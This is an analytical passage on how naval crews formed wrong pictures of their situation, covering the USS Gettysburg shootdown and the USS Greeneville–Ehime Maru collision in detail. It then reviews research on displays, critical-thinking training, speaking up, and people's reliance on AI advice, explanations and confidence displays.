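In December 2024, another cruiser of the same class shot down an aircraft that posed no threat. The USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose group had entered the Red Sea seven days earlier. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the group had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen hours before the shootdown. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

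As in 1988, the crew therefore had good reason to expect an attack. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* recounts that they mistook two US Navy F/A-18F fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. One missile hit, and the two aviators aboard ejected and survived. The other missile narrowly missed.

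The fighters appeared as "unknown" on the Gettysburg's screens, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of failed equipment and rushed training. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misreported correct data on their consoles, the Gettysburg crew had a display that did not identify the aircraft as friendly, so looking at it more carefully might not have been enough.

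The U.S. Navy attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the carrier group, of cohesion across the group, and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates challenge a doubtful decision until someone deals with it. On the Vincennes, the officer who said "possible COMAIR" spoke up once and received only a raised hand in response.

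Ubiratã Online reports that investigators found the Gettysburg's captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Such a finding explains little about an error unless it specifies what the person wrongly believed. In this case, the captain mistook friendly fighters for missiles. The same article reports that a German warship mistakenly fired at an American drone over the Red Sea in February 2024, but a radar malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it.

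Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, whereas the later investigation found the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. The facts of the two cases differed, but so did the standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information that he had and used, while the later investigators considered everything available to the Gettysburg's captain. Rogers's actions would have been harder to defend by the later standard, because a display beside him showed the airliner's true altitude.

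## Submarines: the USS Greeneville and the problem of estimating range

The Vincennes's computers had the airliner's correct height and distance, but a submerged submarine usually measures only the direction a ship's noise comes from, and its crew has to work out everything else.

Crews listen with *passive sonar*, a set of underwater microphones. It gives a contact's *bearing*, or compass direction, but not its range. Loudness is a poor guide to range, since a noisy tanker far away can sound as loud as a quiet boat nearby. In *Leading in the Dark*, Frade (2026), who commanded the Portuguese submarine Arpão from 2016 to 2018, calls this uncertainty structural. Better equipment can't remove it, because layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound and background noise hides contacts.

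*Active sonar* measures range by sending out a pulse of sound and timing the echo. Submarines avoid it on patrol because the pulse reveals them. The USS Greeneville did not need to hide on the day she sank the Ehime Maru. But active sonar can also miss ships, produce false echoes and drown out the passive sonar, according to the admirals who led the Navy's inquiry, Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues (2001), in *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville*.

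### Finding the range by turning

*Target motion analysis* estimates a contact's range, course and speed from the way its bearing changes. Submariners call a set of these estimates a *solution*. The method rests on one formula:

speed across the line of sight = range × bearing rate

The line of sight runs from the submarine to the contact. The bearing rate is how fast the bearing changes, in radians. One degree is about 0.01745 radians, and one knot is about 34 yards a minute.

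Suppose a submarine is heading straight at a contact whose bearing drifts to the right by 1 degree a minute. If the contact is 4,000 yards away, it is moving to the right at 4,000 × 0.01745, or about 70 yards a minute, which is about 2 knots. If it is 9,000 yards away, the same drift means it is moving to the right at about 4.7 knots. A fishing boat could easily be moving at either speed. Listening for longer on the same course gives a more exact bearing rate, but it doesn't show which range is right.

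The submarine can find out by changing its own movement. Suppose it turns and now moves left across the line of sight at 10 knots. Relative to the submarine, the contact moves to the right 10 knots faster than before, whatever its range. But this affects the bearing much more if the contact is close.

| | Contact at 4,000 yards | Contact at 9,000 yards |
|---|---|---|
| First leg: relative speed across the line | 2.1 knots | 4.7 knots |
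| First leg: bearing rate | 1.0° a minute | 1.0° a minute |
| Second leg: relative speed across the line | 12.1 knots | 14.7 knots |
| Second leg: bearing rate | 5.8° a minute | 3.1° a minute |

The range is therefore the change in the submarine's own speed across the line, divided by the change in bearing rate. This simple version assumes that the contact keeps its course and speed, that its range changes little between the legs, and that the bearings have little error. Nathman and colleagues describe a good leg as about three minutes at a steady course and depth and about 10 knots. The crew also turns the submarine to listen in the *baffles*, the arc behind it where its own noise hides other ships.

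A steady bearing is the most dangerous case because the other ship could be far away or on a collision course. A very distant ship has an almost steady bearing because its movement is small compared with its range. At 20,000 yards, a relative motion of 5 knots across the line between the vessels shifts the bearing by only half a degree a minute. On a collision course, the bearing stays steady because neither vessel is moving across that line relative to the other. An officer on a ship's bridge can see the other vessel growing larger, but a sonar operator sees much the same line on the screen in both cases.

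### A day trip from Pearl Harbor

The Greeneville left Pearl Harbor on the morning of 9 February 2001 with 106 crew, 16 civilian guests and the chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force. The trip's only purpose was to entertain the guests, although Navy instructions forbade sailing solely for visitors.

Investigators knew the two vessels' movements unusually well. The sonar system had logged the submarine's course, speed and depth every second, and four separate reconstructions of the vessels' tracks agreed. They knew less about what the crew had heard and seen. The NTSB's *Marine Accident Brief* (2005) recounts that the crew had used the sonar recorder to play whale sounds to the guests and forgot to switch it back to recording. Nobody recorded the periscope video either. Much of what follows about the crew's beliefs therefore comes from their later testimony.

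Before the submarine sailed, the navigator found that a sonar repeater in the control room was broken. This screen let the *officer of the deck*, who directs the submarine's movements, follow contacts without leaving his post. The captain, Commander Scott Waddle, knew about the fault and expected his officers to visit the sonar room more often, but he didn't tell them so. The officer of the deck that afternoon never went there between the start of the demonstrations and the collision.

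At 12:32 the sonar operators detected the Ehime Maru, a Japanese training ship for fisheries students, about 20 nautical miles to the north. She became contact S-13. The fire control technician, who worked out solutions, first assumed she was approaching, as he always did to be careful. The method also assumes a constant speed, but she moved slowly at first while her crew stowed the anchor, then sped up to 11 knots. At 12:40 the submarine made a turn that could have served as a second leg, but it put the Ehime Maru in the baffles, and the operators lost her until 12:55.

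At about 12:58 the technician changed his solution to show her moving away. This went against the rule he later described to the NTSB, that a contact with a steady bearing is probably closing. The Greeneville then sailed roughly north for half an hour, which gave him no way to test the new solution.

| Time | Range and direction in the fire control system | Reconstructed range of the Ehime Maru, closing throughout |
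|---|---|---|
| 13:14 | 15,000 yards, moving away | 15,000 yards |
| 13:25 | 14,000 yards, moving away | 10,000 yards |
| 13:31 | 14,000 yards, moving away | 6,000 yards |
| 13:33 | 15,000 yards, moving away | 5,000 yards |
| 13:37:18 | 16,000 yards, moving away | under 3,000 yards |
| 13:37:48 | 4,000 yards, approaching | 2,500 yards |
| 13:40 | 3,000 yards, approaching | 2,200 yards |

At 13:14 the estimated range was right, and only the estimated course was wrong. A ship sailing almost directly away from the submarine and one sailing almost directly towards it can both have a nearly steady bearing, so the false solution fitted the sonar data well enough.

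The captain looked at the sonar and fire control displays at about that time, found them consistent, and concluded that he had two distant contacts near the coast of Oahu. But their agreement was weak evidence, since the fire control system got its bearings from the sonar. He also checked the ship's position on the chart but did not notice that her recent track was nearly all north and south.

### Ninety-one seconds on one course

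The guests' lunch had run late, and the demonstrations began at 13:16 instead of 12:30. The submarine was due off the harbour entrance at 14:00. When the executive officer, the second in command, reminded the captain of this, he replied, "well, I guess we are going to be late."

The captain ordered steep dives and climbs, then high-speed turns, and described the manoeuvres to the guests. The sonar supervisor said the turns made the sonar screens look like "spaghetti". The last demonstration would be an emergency ascent, in which compressed air forces water out of the ballast tanks and the submarine rises rapidly to the surface. Before that, the crew had to come up to periscope depth and check that the area was clear.

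At 13:31 the captain told the officer of the deck to be at periscope depth in five minutes, although the steps in his own standing orders took at least eight. The captain testified that he knew the order was close to impossible and meant it as a goal for a slow, methodical officer. To save time, the officer skipped the required briefing, at which he, the sonar supervisor and the technician would have compared what they knew.

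The submarine spent 91 seconds on a course of 340 degrees, and her speed and depth were nearly steady for only about 20 of them. The raw data from this leg showed the Ehime Maru's bearing drifting right by 6 degrees a minute. At the range of 15,000 yards in the fire control system, this drift would require a relative speed across the line of sight of about 47 knots. The Greeneville was making 18 knots at most, so the Ehime Maru would have had to contribute nearly 30. At 5,000 yards, the same drift requires about 16 knots, which two ordinary vessels can easily produce.

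The sonar operators knew what such a bearing rate meant, but they did not notice it among the tangled traces left by the turns. Nathman and colleagues concluded that the operators would have recognized it if the submarine had held its course for three minutes, by which time the rate would have reached 11 degrees a minute.

Instead, the captain ordered a turn to 120 degrees to clear the baffles. On the new course, the Greeneville kept pace with the Ehime Maru across the line of sight, so the bearing stayed at about 21 degrees. The crew took the steady bearing to mean that the ship was distant, but the two vessels were now on a collision course. Comparing the two legs could have revealed the error. The bearing rate changed by six degrees a minute with the turn, but on the recorded courses it could have changed by only two or three if the ship had been 15,000 yards away.

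The crew also lost track of which contacts they had. A new contact, S-14, appeared just as the turn began, and soon afterwards S-12 faded into the baffles. The captain expected two contacts, S-12 and S-13. He later remembered hearing a report of two, but by then they were S-13 and S-14. Because the number matched what he expected, he had no reason to ask. He said that without the repeater, and without the contact numbers in his head, he hadn't recognized S-14 as new.

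The captain then announced, "I have a good feel for the contact picture." The technician, who knew that S-14 was a new contact with very little data, took this to mean that the captain knew about it too. The executive officer was in the sonar room and expected another leg. When the captain ordered the ascent to periscope depth instead, the executive officer assumed that the captain and the officer of the deck had got good enough solutions from the technician, but neither had asked him for one. The visiting chief of staff believed that the crew had completed two proper legs. He also thought that things were moving faster than he liked, and planned to mention it back in port.

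### Sixty-six seconds at periscope depth

At 13:38:40 the Greeneville reached periscope depth, less than a mile and a quarter from the Ehime Maru. The officer of the deck made three quick sweeps of the horizon and reported "no close contacts". He had just started the next part of the search when the captain took over the periscope.

Navy guidance called for more than three minutes of searching on first reaching periscope depth. The captain searched for a total of 66 seconds. During that time he had the submarine raised two feet to see over the swells, looked along the two bearings where he believed the contacts were, and saw nothing. One of these bearings, 020 degrees, was almost exactly the direction of the Ehime Maru. He later suggested that the ship had been just to the right of his field of view at high magnification, and that he missed her when he swept past at low magnification.

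The Ehime Maru was hard to see because its hull was white against a white haze, the waves were four to six feet high, and it was angled so that only half its length showed. That morning the navigator had struggled to find a white trawler again at 8,000 yards through the same periscope, but he did not tell the captain or the officers who relieved him.

The captain thought the ships he was looking for were too far away to see, so he expected an empty horizon. Seeing no ships should not have reassured him much. If a short search in haze misses a nearby white ship half the time (an invented figure), finding nothing only halves the odds that one is there.

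The crew could also detect ships at this depth by their radar signals, which operators in a separate room listened for. The Ehime Maru's radar was on. The operators heard several radars but none strong enough to count as close, and reported this after hearing the officer of the deck say the same. Nathman and colleagues found that the Ehime Maru's signal would have become strong enough to count as close if the submarine had stayed up longer. The short time at this depth weakened both the visual and radar searches, even though they used different equipment.

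The captain then ordered an unannounced emergency dive, partly as training and partly to get down and back up before the ships on the surface moved. The submarine turned left towards the harbour as it dived, and at 13:42:25 the crew began the emergency ascent, which nobody can stop once it has started. Guests sat at two of the controls, with crew members' hands over or beside theirs. Fifty seconds later the Greeneville came up under the Ehime Maru, and its rudder cut through the ship's hull. The Ehime Maru sank in less than ten minutes. Nine of the 35 people aboard died, four of them students.

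### The range that nobody reported

The technician had entered a roughly correct solution more than five minutes before the collision. At 13:37:48, as the submarine rose towards periscope depth, he changed the solution for S-13 from a ship moving away at 16,000 yards to one approaching at 4,000. The dots on his screen, which compare the bearings a solution predicts with those the sonar receives, lined up at once. The data from the 340-degree leg had made this possible, because the computer had processed the rapid drift in bearing that the sonar operators couldn't see.

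The new range was still about 1,500 yards too long, but it was within the 4,000 yards at which the captain's standing orders required the technician to report a contact. The technician told Nathman and colleagues that he had not noticed the range. He was rushing to update every contact, paying most attention to S-14, and watching another display for rapid changes in bearing.

By his account, he first noticed that S-13 looked close during the emergency dive, at about 13:40, when the solution gave its range as 3,000 yards. He had just heard two officers say they saw no ships, and he had seen none himself on the monitor showing the periscope view. He decided that the solution was wrong and said nothing, though almost two and a half minutes remained before the ascent began.

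The NTSB reports that he also gave a somewhat different account, in which he already thought at periscope depth that S-13 was 5,000 to 6,000 yards away. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both he had a much shorter range for the ship than the captain did and did not pass it on.

He also testified that he changed the range to 9,000 yards because of the searches. He remembered doing this just before the emergency ascent, but the recorded data show that he entered the change at 13:43:48, about 30 seconds after the collision. Nathman and colleagues report this time in their findings but still criticize him for the change in their opinions. The change came too late to have caused the accident, though it does suggest how firmly he disbelieved the shorter range.

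The system then showed S-13 travelling at 99 knots, because the formula gives a higher speed for the same change in bearing when the range is longer. Ignoring the submarine's own motion, a ship moving across the line of sight at 99 knots and 9,000 yards away changes bearing by about 21 degrees a minute. A ship 500 yards away could produce the same change at 5 or 6 knots. The technician couldn't explain why he had not questioned the figure.

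In the terms used earlier for trust in automation, the machine was right and the operator did not follow it. He had some reason to doubt it. He said that his ranges were off more than half the time and that fire control is only as good as the manoeuvres behind it, and the manoeuvres that afternoon had been poor. The captain's apparent confidence also mattered, because the operator had assumed throughout that the captain knew where the contacts were and was looking in the right places. But he was not simply deferring to rank, since he had looked at the periscope picture himself.

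His doubt was a reason to ask for another look, not to keep quiet. A mistaken report would have taken a few minutes of the captain's time and perhaps embarrassed him in front of his guests. Keeping quiet risked far more, so even a small chance that the solution was right made it worth reporting, and the standing order did not require him to believe it first.

### A ferry in the North Channel

On 6 November 2018, the crew of the ferry Stena Superfast VII, crossing from Belfast to Cairnryan in Scotland, saw the periscope of a submerged Royal Navy submarine close ahead. The officer of the watch turned the ferry to avoid it. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2020 that there had been a serious risk of collision. It found that the submarine's control room team had overestimated the ferry's range and underestimated its speed, so decisions based on these estimates could have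 seemed rational at the time.

The two errors make each other worse. Suppose a ferry is 4,000 yards away and coming straight at the submarine at 20 knots. She will arrive in about six minutes. A team that believes she is 8,000 yards away and doing 15 knots thinks it has nearly sixteen. (These figures are invented.)

Trusting the display more could have saved nine lives on the Greeneville, but it would have made things worse for the team if the false range was on their display. Unlike a depth gauge, though, a submarine's display of a distant ship may show an estimate that someone in the room entered or accepted earlier, presented as a symbol with a number beside it. A team misled by such a display may have been misled by its own earlier guess, as the Greeneville's captain was when he looked at the fire control screens at 13:14.

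### What is known and what is assumed

Frade advises commanders to keep asking what the sensors show and what the team has inferred from them. Otherwise, he warns, the whole team comes to treat assumptions as facts and works from a flawed understanding of the situation. The distinction is easy to apply to the Greeneville in hindsight.

| What the captain believed | What the crew had to go on |
|---|---|
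| There were two contacts, the same ones as before | Reports of two or three contacts, one of them new |
| S-13 was far away | A steady bearing, just after a rapid drift that nobody had noticed |
| S-13 was near the coast | A solution that no good second leg had tested |
| No ship was close enough to matter | A short search in haze that found nothing |

He would have learned from the entries on the right only that he didn't know whether a ship was close, but that was reason enough to stay on course for another minute and a half.

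Before committing himself, Frade also asks what will happen if he is wrong and whether he can manage it. This habit fits the Greeneville case even better. The captain could have corrected a mistaken course or depth, but not an emergency ascent.

Frade's article is one commander's recollection, and he now works for a company that makes submarine weapon systems. He describes tracking a contact for nearly nine hours before releasing his weapons, but doesn't say whether his final picture of it was right, so the episode can't be used as evidence that his habits work. He writes that, at the moment of decision, the commander quickly checks the displays to make sure the data support the mental model built up over the previous hours. That habit might have failed on the Greeneville, because its captain did much the same before the manoeuvres and the displays were consistent with what he believed.

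### Individual fault, teamwork and procedure

Nathman and colleagues name three principal causes: an "artificial urgency" created by the captain, his disregard for standard procedures and his own orders, and the failure of the people tracking contacts to work together. An admiral later found the captain guilty of dereliction of duty and of negligently hazarding a vessel. The captain lost his command and retired. The technician and the officer of the deck also faced disciplinary hearings.

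The case against the captain is strong because he personally set the five-minute goal, cut short the leg and took over the periscope search. It is less clear that he did so because he was late. He denied being in a hurry, and the executive officer's impression was that lateness did not worry him. But he had the engineers break off a routine test of the reactor's coolant so that the demonstrations could start, and the officer of the deck thought he seemed frustrated by the delay. He may have been in a rush, or he may have been so sure the sea was empty that the remaining steps seemed like formalities. He testified that he left out parts of his standing orders because he judged them unnecessary at the time. Either haste or certainty could explain the short leg, but only certainty explains why he did not expect to see ships when he searched the horizon.

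Nobody corrected the captain, and individual fault doesn't explain why. The sonar room, the technician and the executive officer each had information he lacked, and each assumed that he had it or didn't need it. Men on the Vincennes also relied on colleagues rather than on the instruments, but their captain received a false report from a subordinate, whereas the Greeneville's captain never received the accurate information his crew had. Evidence from before the accident suggests that the crew depended on him too much. His admiral had told him in March 2000 not to "run too fast" and to give his crew room to grow. In January 2001 the navigator warned him that his habit of directing everything was depriving his officers of training. He replied that they would learn by watching him do it correctly.

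The crew could challenge a solution, as they did shortly before the ascent to periscope depth. An off-duty sonar technician thought one contact might be closing and took his concern to the fire control technician and the executive officer, who checked and attributed what he had seen to the submarine's own speed. He later gave the wrong number for this contact, but Nathman and colleagues worked out that it was probably S-12. Nobody questioned the solution for S-13 in this way. The sonar operator responsible for detecting contacts said he had told his supervisor that S-13 was getting louder, but the supervisor did not remember this.

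The guests' role is disputed. They stood between the technician and the paper plot on which he was supposed to record contacts, and he stopped keeping it at about 13:00 without telling anyone. Yet he testified that they did not interfere with his work, and told the NTSB that he had never kept the plot when civilians were in the control room. The room held 25 to 30 people, slightly fewer than the 31 present at battle stations. The inquiry nevertheless judged that the guests had hindered the flow of information. Their presence as an audience probably mattered at least as much as any physical obstruction, because both the chief of staff and the captain had reasons not to interrupt the demonstration.

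Following procedure on the three-minute leg would have been the most reliable way to avoid the collision. Nathman and colleagues say only that a report from the technician "may" have prevented it, since the captain might have dismissed the report after his own search. They are sure that a proper periscope search would have found the Ehime Maru, which seems likely at that distance but is harder to prove in haze. The three-minute leg did not depend on the captain's openness or anyone's eyesight, because the rapid drift was already in the recorded data and the operators only needed a steady course for long enough to see it.

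The rules were therefore adequate, but the crew had got used to working around them. An unqualified sailor was standing one of the sonar watches without a dedicated supervisor, a practice that had become informally accepted on board. Nine of the 13 people at the forward watch stations that afternoon were not the ones on the signed list. The Greeneville had been testing equipment for special forces and was outside the normal cycle of deployments, so her squadron had not given her a formal tactical examination since 1998. A staff officer told the NTSB that visitors from the squadron had seen a clean ship and a proud crew, but that a closer look would have shown signs of trouble. The new chief of the sonar division had already said that his team needed more practice at target motion analysis and estimating range, and he and six of his sonar operators were ashore for training on 9 February.

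## Methods for detecting a wrong picture, and the evidence for them

The Greeneville's crew knew they could test their estimate of the Ehime Maru's range by holding a steady course for three minutes, but nobody thought the picture needed testing. A remedy for wrong pictures therefore has to show people errors they aren't looking for, or get them to check even when they have no doubts.

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers developed a new display and several kinds of training, and tested them on officers in simulators.

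### Showing where an aircraft has been

People can easily misread or misremember a single number on a screen. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that in early TADMUS tests, experienced teams using the Navy's existing displays recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's past actions to another. Some teams also kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. These mistakes resemble the ones suspected on the Vincennes, so the ship's crew may not have been unusually careless.

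The programme's prototype display plotted the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, and replayed its path each time an officer selected it. The later version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. On such a plot, Flight 655 would have appeared as a steadily rising line, so an operator who misread the latest number would still have seen the climb by glancing at the line. The plot would not have helped an officer who had selected the wrong track, because it would have shown the wrong aircraft's history just as clearly.

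Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions a person had to accept to believe it. The designers left the decision to the officers and avoided filtering the data.

Eight expert teams tried an early version of the new display. Each team centred on a captain and the tactical action officer who helped him fight the ship. The teams ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display beside the usual ones and two without it. At set moments, the experimenters asked which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not late. They also took significantly more of the defensive actions that the rules required against imminent threats.

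These results show that the teams recognized threats better. Morrison and colleagues do not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft the teams wrongly attacked, although this was the error that prompted the programme. The officers thought the panel of evidence would help prevent such attacks, but their opinion is weak evidence. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, a Navy human factors researcher describes an experiment that gave submarine officers a new kind of information. The officers thought it would help them fire sooner but would not make their solutions more accurate. Their solutions became more accurate, but they fired no sooner.

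The experimenters could not test the panels separately, so nobody can tell from this trial whether the altitude plot, the list of evidence or something else caused the difference. The display also took up a lot of attention. Observers who checked once a minute found the captains and tactical action officers using it about two thirds of the time.

### Showing what the crew does not know

The Greeneville's fire control system showed a single range for the Ehime Maru, although the bearings were consistent with many. A display could draw a band along the bearing to cover every range the data allow, then shorten it once the submarine had turned and gathered a second set of bearings. The crew could then see when a contact's range had not yet been tested against a second set.

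According to an article for the Naval Submarine League, spatial and moving displays of uncertainty often work better than words or numbers, though its author calls the research sparse and gives no figures. With a dozen untested contacts, the bands could cover much of the screen. They would also include only the uncertainty that the software allowed for. If the software assumed a steady speed while a ship was speeding up, as the Ehime Maru was, the true range could lie outside the band.

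Access to raw data protects commanders against a different error, accepting a wrong conclusion from a computer or colleague. The same author finds that experts often check such conclusions against the raw data, and that they move between plots, sonar and fire control instead of staying at one screen. But people don't always use the data they have. The air adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him but relied on what people told him.

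More data can even make matters worse. Captain Toti, a retired submarine commander, writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that surface crews often have so much data that they struggle to interpret it, yet feel more confident because of it. This is his impression from a long career, not a measurement. He recommends that crews ask themselves whether what the machine shows makes sense, which requires no extra screen, but he admits they usually can't do this with the output of a three-dimensional air-defence radar.

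### Training officers to attack their own story

A captain can have every fact right and still connect them into a false story. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe a TADMUS course aimed at this error. They based it on interviews with officers about nine incidents in which a ship's officers had to decide whether to fire on a contact without knowing its intentions.

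Trainees first build a story around their assessment. If they think an aircraft is hostile, for example, they work out why it chose this ship, how it found the ship, and what it will do next. They compare the story with what they have observed and explain anything that does not fit. Then they judge whether the story needs too many unlikely assumptions. Meanwhile, they plan for the possibility that they are wrong.

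In the next exercise, they imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false even though every observation is true, and they must explain how this could be. They then assume that this explanation is also wrong and give another. Each explanation exposes something they had taken for granted.

One incident used in the course shows how this works. An aircraft flew low and slowly towards an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, without answering transponder queries. Everything except its speed suggested an attack. The air-defence officer supposed that it was hostile and tried to explain why it was slow. A pilot searching for the ship by eye would not fly in a straight line. A pilot who already knew where the ship was would fly straight at it, but this aircraft's course was slightly off. A pilot searching by radar would give off signals, and there were none.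 The only explanation left was that the pilot meant to fire blind, which the officer found implausible. The officer held his fire and warned the aircraft by pointing a fire control radar at it. The pilot immediately switched on the transponder and identified the aircraft as friendly.

The same exercise would have taken the Greeneville's crew little time. If the crystal ball had shown that the Ehime Maru was close, they would have had to explain her steady bearing, and submariners learn that a ship on a collision course keeps a steady bearing.

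Two trials of the course used simulated scenarios that paused three times for written questions.

| | Surface Warfare Officers School | Naval Postgraduate School |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 40 trained, 20 controls | 35 trained, no controls |
| Training | 90 minutes | Two sessions of two hours |
| Conflicting evidence identified per pause | 1.4 items, against 0.9 for controls | 2.6 items, against 1.6 before training |
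| Alternative assessments per pause | 3.6, against 3.3 (not significant) | 3.8, against 2.7 before training |
| Agreement with an expert, scenario that improved | 77%, against 43% for controls | 81%, against 60% before training |
| Agreement with an expert, other scenario | No change | No change |

The trained officers clearly found more evidence against an assessment. The evidence that they judged the situation better is weaker. Their agreement with the expert, who had also designed the scenarios, rose in only one scenario of each trial, and in the second trial the rise was significant at only one of the three pauses. Cohen and colleagues also treat agreement among the trainees as a sign of accuracy, but a crew can agree on a false identification, as many of the Vincennes's crew did.

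The test questions asked directly for conflicting evidence and alternatives. The controls answered the same questions, so prompting alone can't explain the difference in the first trial. But in a real CIC, events continue while the captain thinks, and nobody supplies the questions. The trials show that officers can criticize their own story when asked, but not that they will do so unprompted in combat.

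The method could also backfire, because an officer who has practised explaining away awkward evidence may become better at keeping a false belief. For example, an officer could use the Gulf orders' warning about disguised suicide attackers to explain away any reassuring sign. Officers on the course are meant to give up a story that needs too many such explanations, but they have to set that limit themselves.

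### Practising with a machine that fails

Staged failures are a remedy for complacency, or checking a machine too little. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail went on to check its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not completely. The sample was small.

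People can also learn how much to trust a machine's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants improved over repeated trials even when the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or reversed, so that high confidence meant low accuracy. But a captain may face a real missile warning only once or twice in his career, so he would have to learn this in a simulator. The simulated failures would need to resemble real ones. For example, a Patriot crew would have to practice with friendly aircraft that the computer labels as missiles.

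Training time is too short for failures to be as rare as they are at sea, but instructors also have to avoid staging so many that crews think the machine is worse than it is. Such crews might reject correct warnings.

### Getting a second opinion from the crew

Briefings are meant to bring out facts that one person has and another lacks. The briefing skipped on the Greeneville might have done this. In a team version of the TADMUS course, leaders learn to give regular updates that mention missing, unreliable and conflicting evidence, so that others know what information to offer. Cohen and colleagues were still testing this version when they wrote.

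Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) trained naval teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it, and these teams outperformed a control group in a simulator. Briefings take time, however, and a captain who opens one by stating a false conclusion may only spread his mistake.

Permission to contradict the captain should help when someone has noticed the mistake, but it doesn't help people who don't realize they have anything useful to tell him. Toti writes that submarine crews expect even the most junior sailor to correct the captain. Yet nobody corrected the Greeneville's captain, partly because those who knew something useful assumed that he knew it too.

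Training people to speak up may not be enough to make them do so. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who attended it first did not challenge their colleagues significantly more often than the others. Airlines have long used *crew resource management* training to teach crews to share information and question each other. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations of such training in aviation and other fields. Trainees liked it, but its effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether it improved safety.

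A captain can also ask for other people's judgments before he gives his own. Suppose each of three officers has a 40 per cent chance of noticing that an aircraft is an airliner. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. If the first announces "F-14" and the other two simply agree, it is only 40 per cent. But separate judgments also produce more false objections. If each officer has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a real attacker for an airliner, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent. The captain therefore needs a quick way to settle disagreements, such as looking at the altitude himself. (The percentages are invented.)

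Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found experimental support for keeping people's judgments separate. They asked 144 students to estimate the same facts several times. When the students could see each other's answers, their estimates converged and their confidence rose, but the group became no more accurate. The experiment did not involve differences in rank, which may well make the effect stronger.

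Rank is hard to reproduce in team experiments. Roberts and Stanton, in *Macrocognition in Submarine Command and Control*, recorded ten teams of eight in a simulated submarine control room. They found that communication changed with the type of operation and how busy it was, so a routine that suits one task may not suit another. Only one team consisted of Royal Navy submariners. In the other nine, an experimenter played the officer of the watch, so the study provides little evidence about whether a sailor would contradict his own captain.

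### When the machine explains itself

Many recent experiments have tested whether operators are better at rejecting an AI aid's wrong advice when they know the reasons for the advice or the aid's confidence level. The results are mostly discouraging.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave all of them verdicts that were right 75 per cent of the time. Some also saw two separate verdicts for each car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. Disagreement between these two was meant to make people suspicious.

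Instead, they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the separate verdicts raised their acceptance of correct advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but lowered their rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. The effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. People took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, much as the Greeneville's captain was reassured when his sonar and fire control displays agreed.

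The experimenters had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. In ordinary life, agreement between independent sources is usually evidence that they are right, so the participants' habit was more sensible than it looks. Written explanations also increased their acceptance of correct advice but did not measurably help them detect errors. Even the group that saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, and would have done better by always following the AI.

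Explanations can mislead some people more than others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI was wrong and disagreed with a person's first answer. When the AI gave a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with some experience.

Explanations sometimes help people find an AI's errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of problem. In a study of visual puzzles with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. In another study, 80 people solved verbal logic problems with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5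 per cent of the problems right and corrected 27.5 per cent of its errors. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent right and corrected 47.5 per cent of its errors.

The difference probably arises because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the problem, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. Other results fit this interpretation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. If an air-defence system said "hostile because it is descending", the captain could check that claim against the altitude, whereas "hostile, based on its flight profile" would give the captain no such claim to check.

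Confidence displays have a similar weakness. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts how uncertain an AI was about blood cell images, but they still agreed with it in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Five people are too few to estimate a general rate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a larger experiment, compared several ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking the relationships between statements led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's own account of its uncertainty instead of checking the answers independently.

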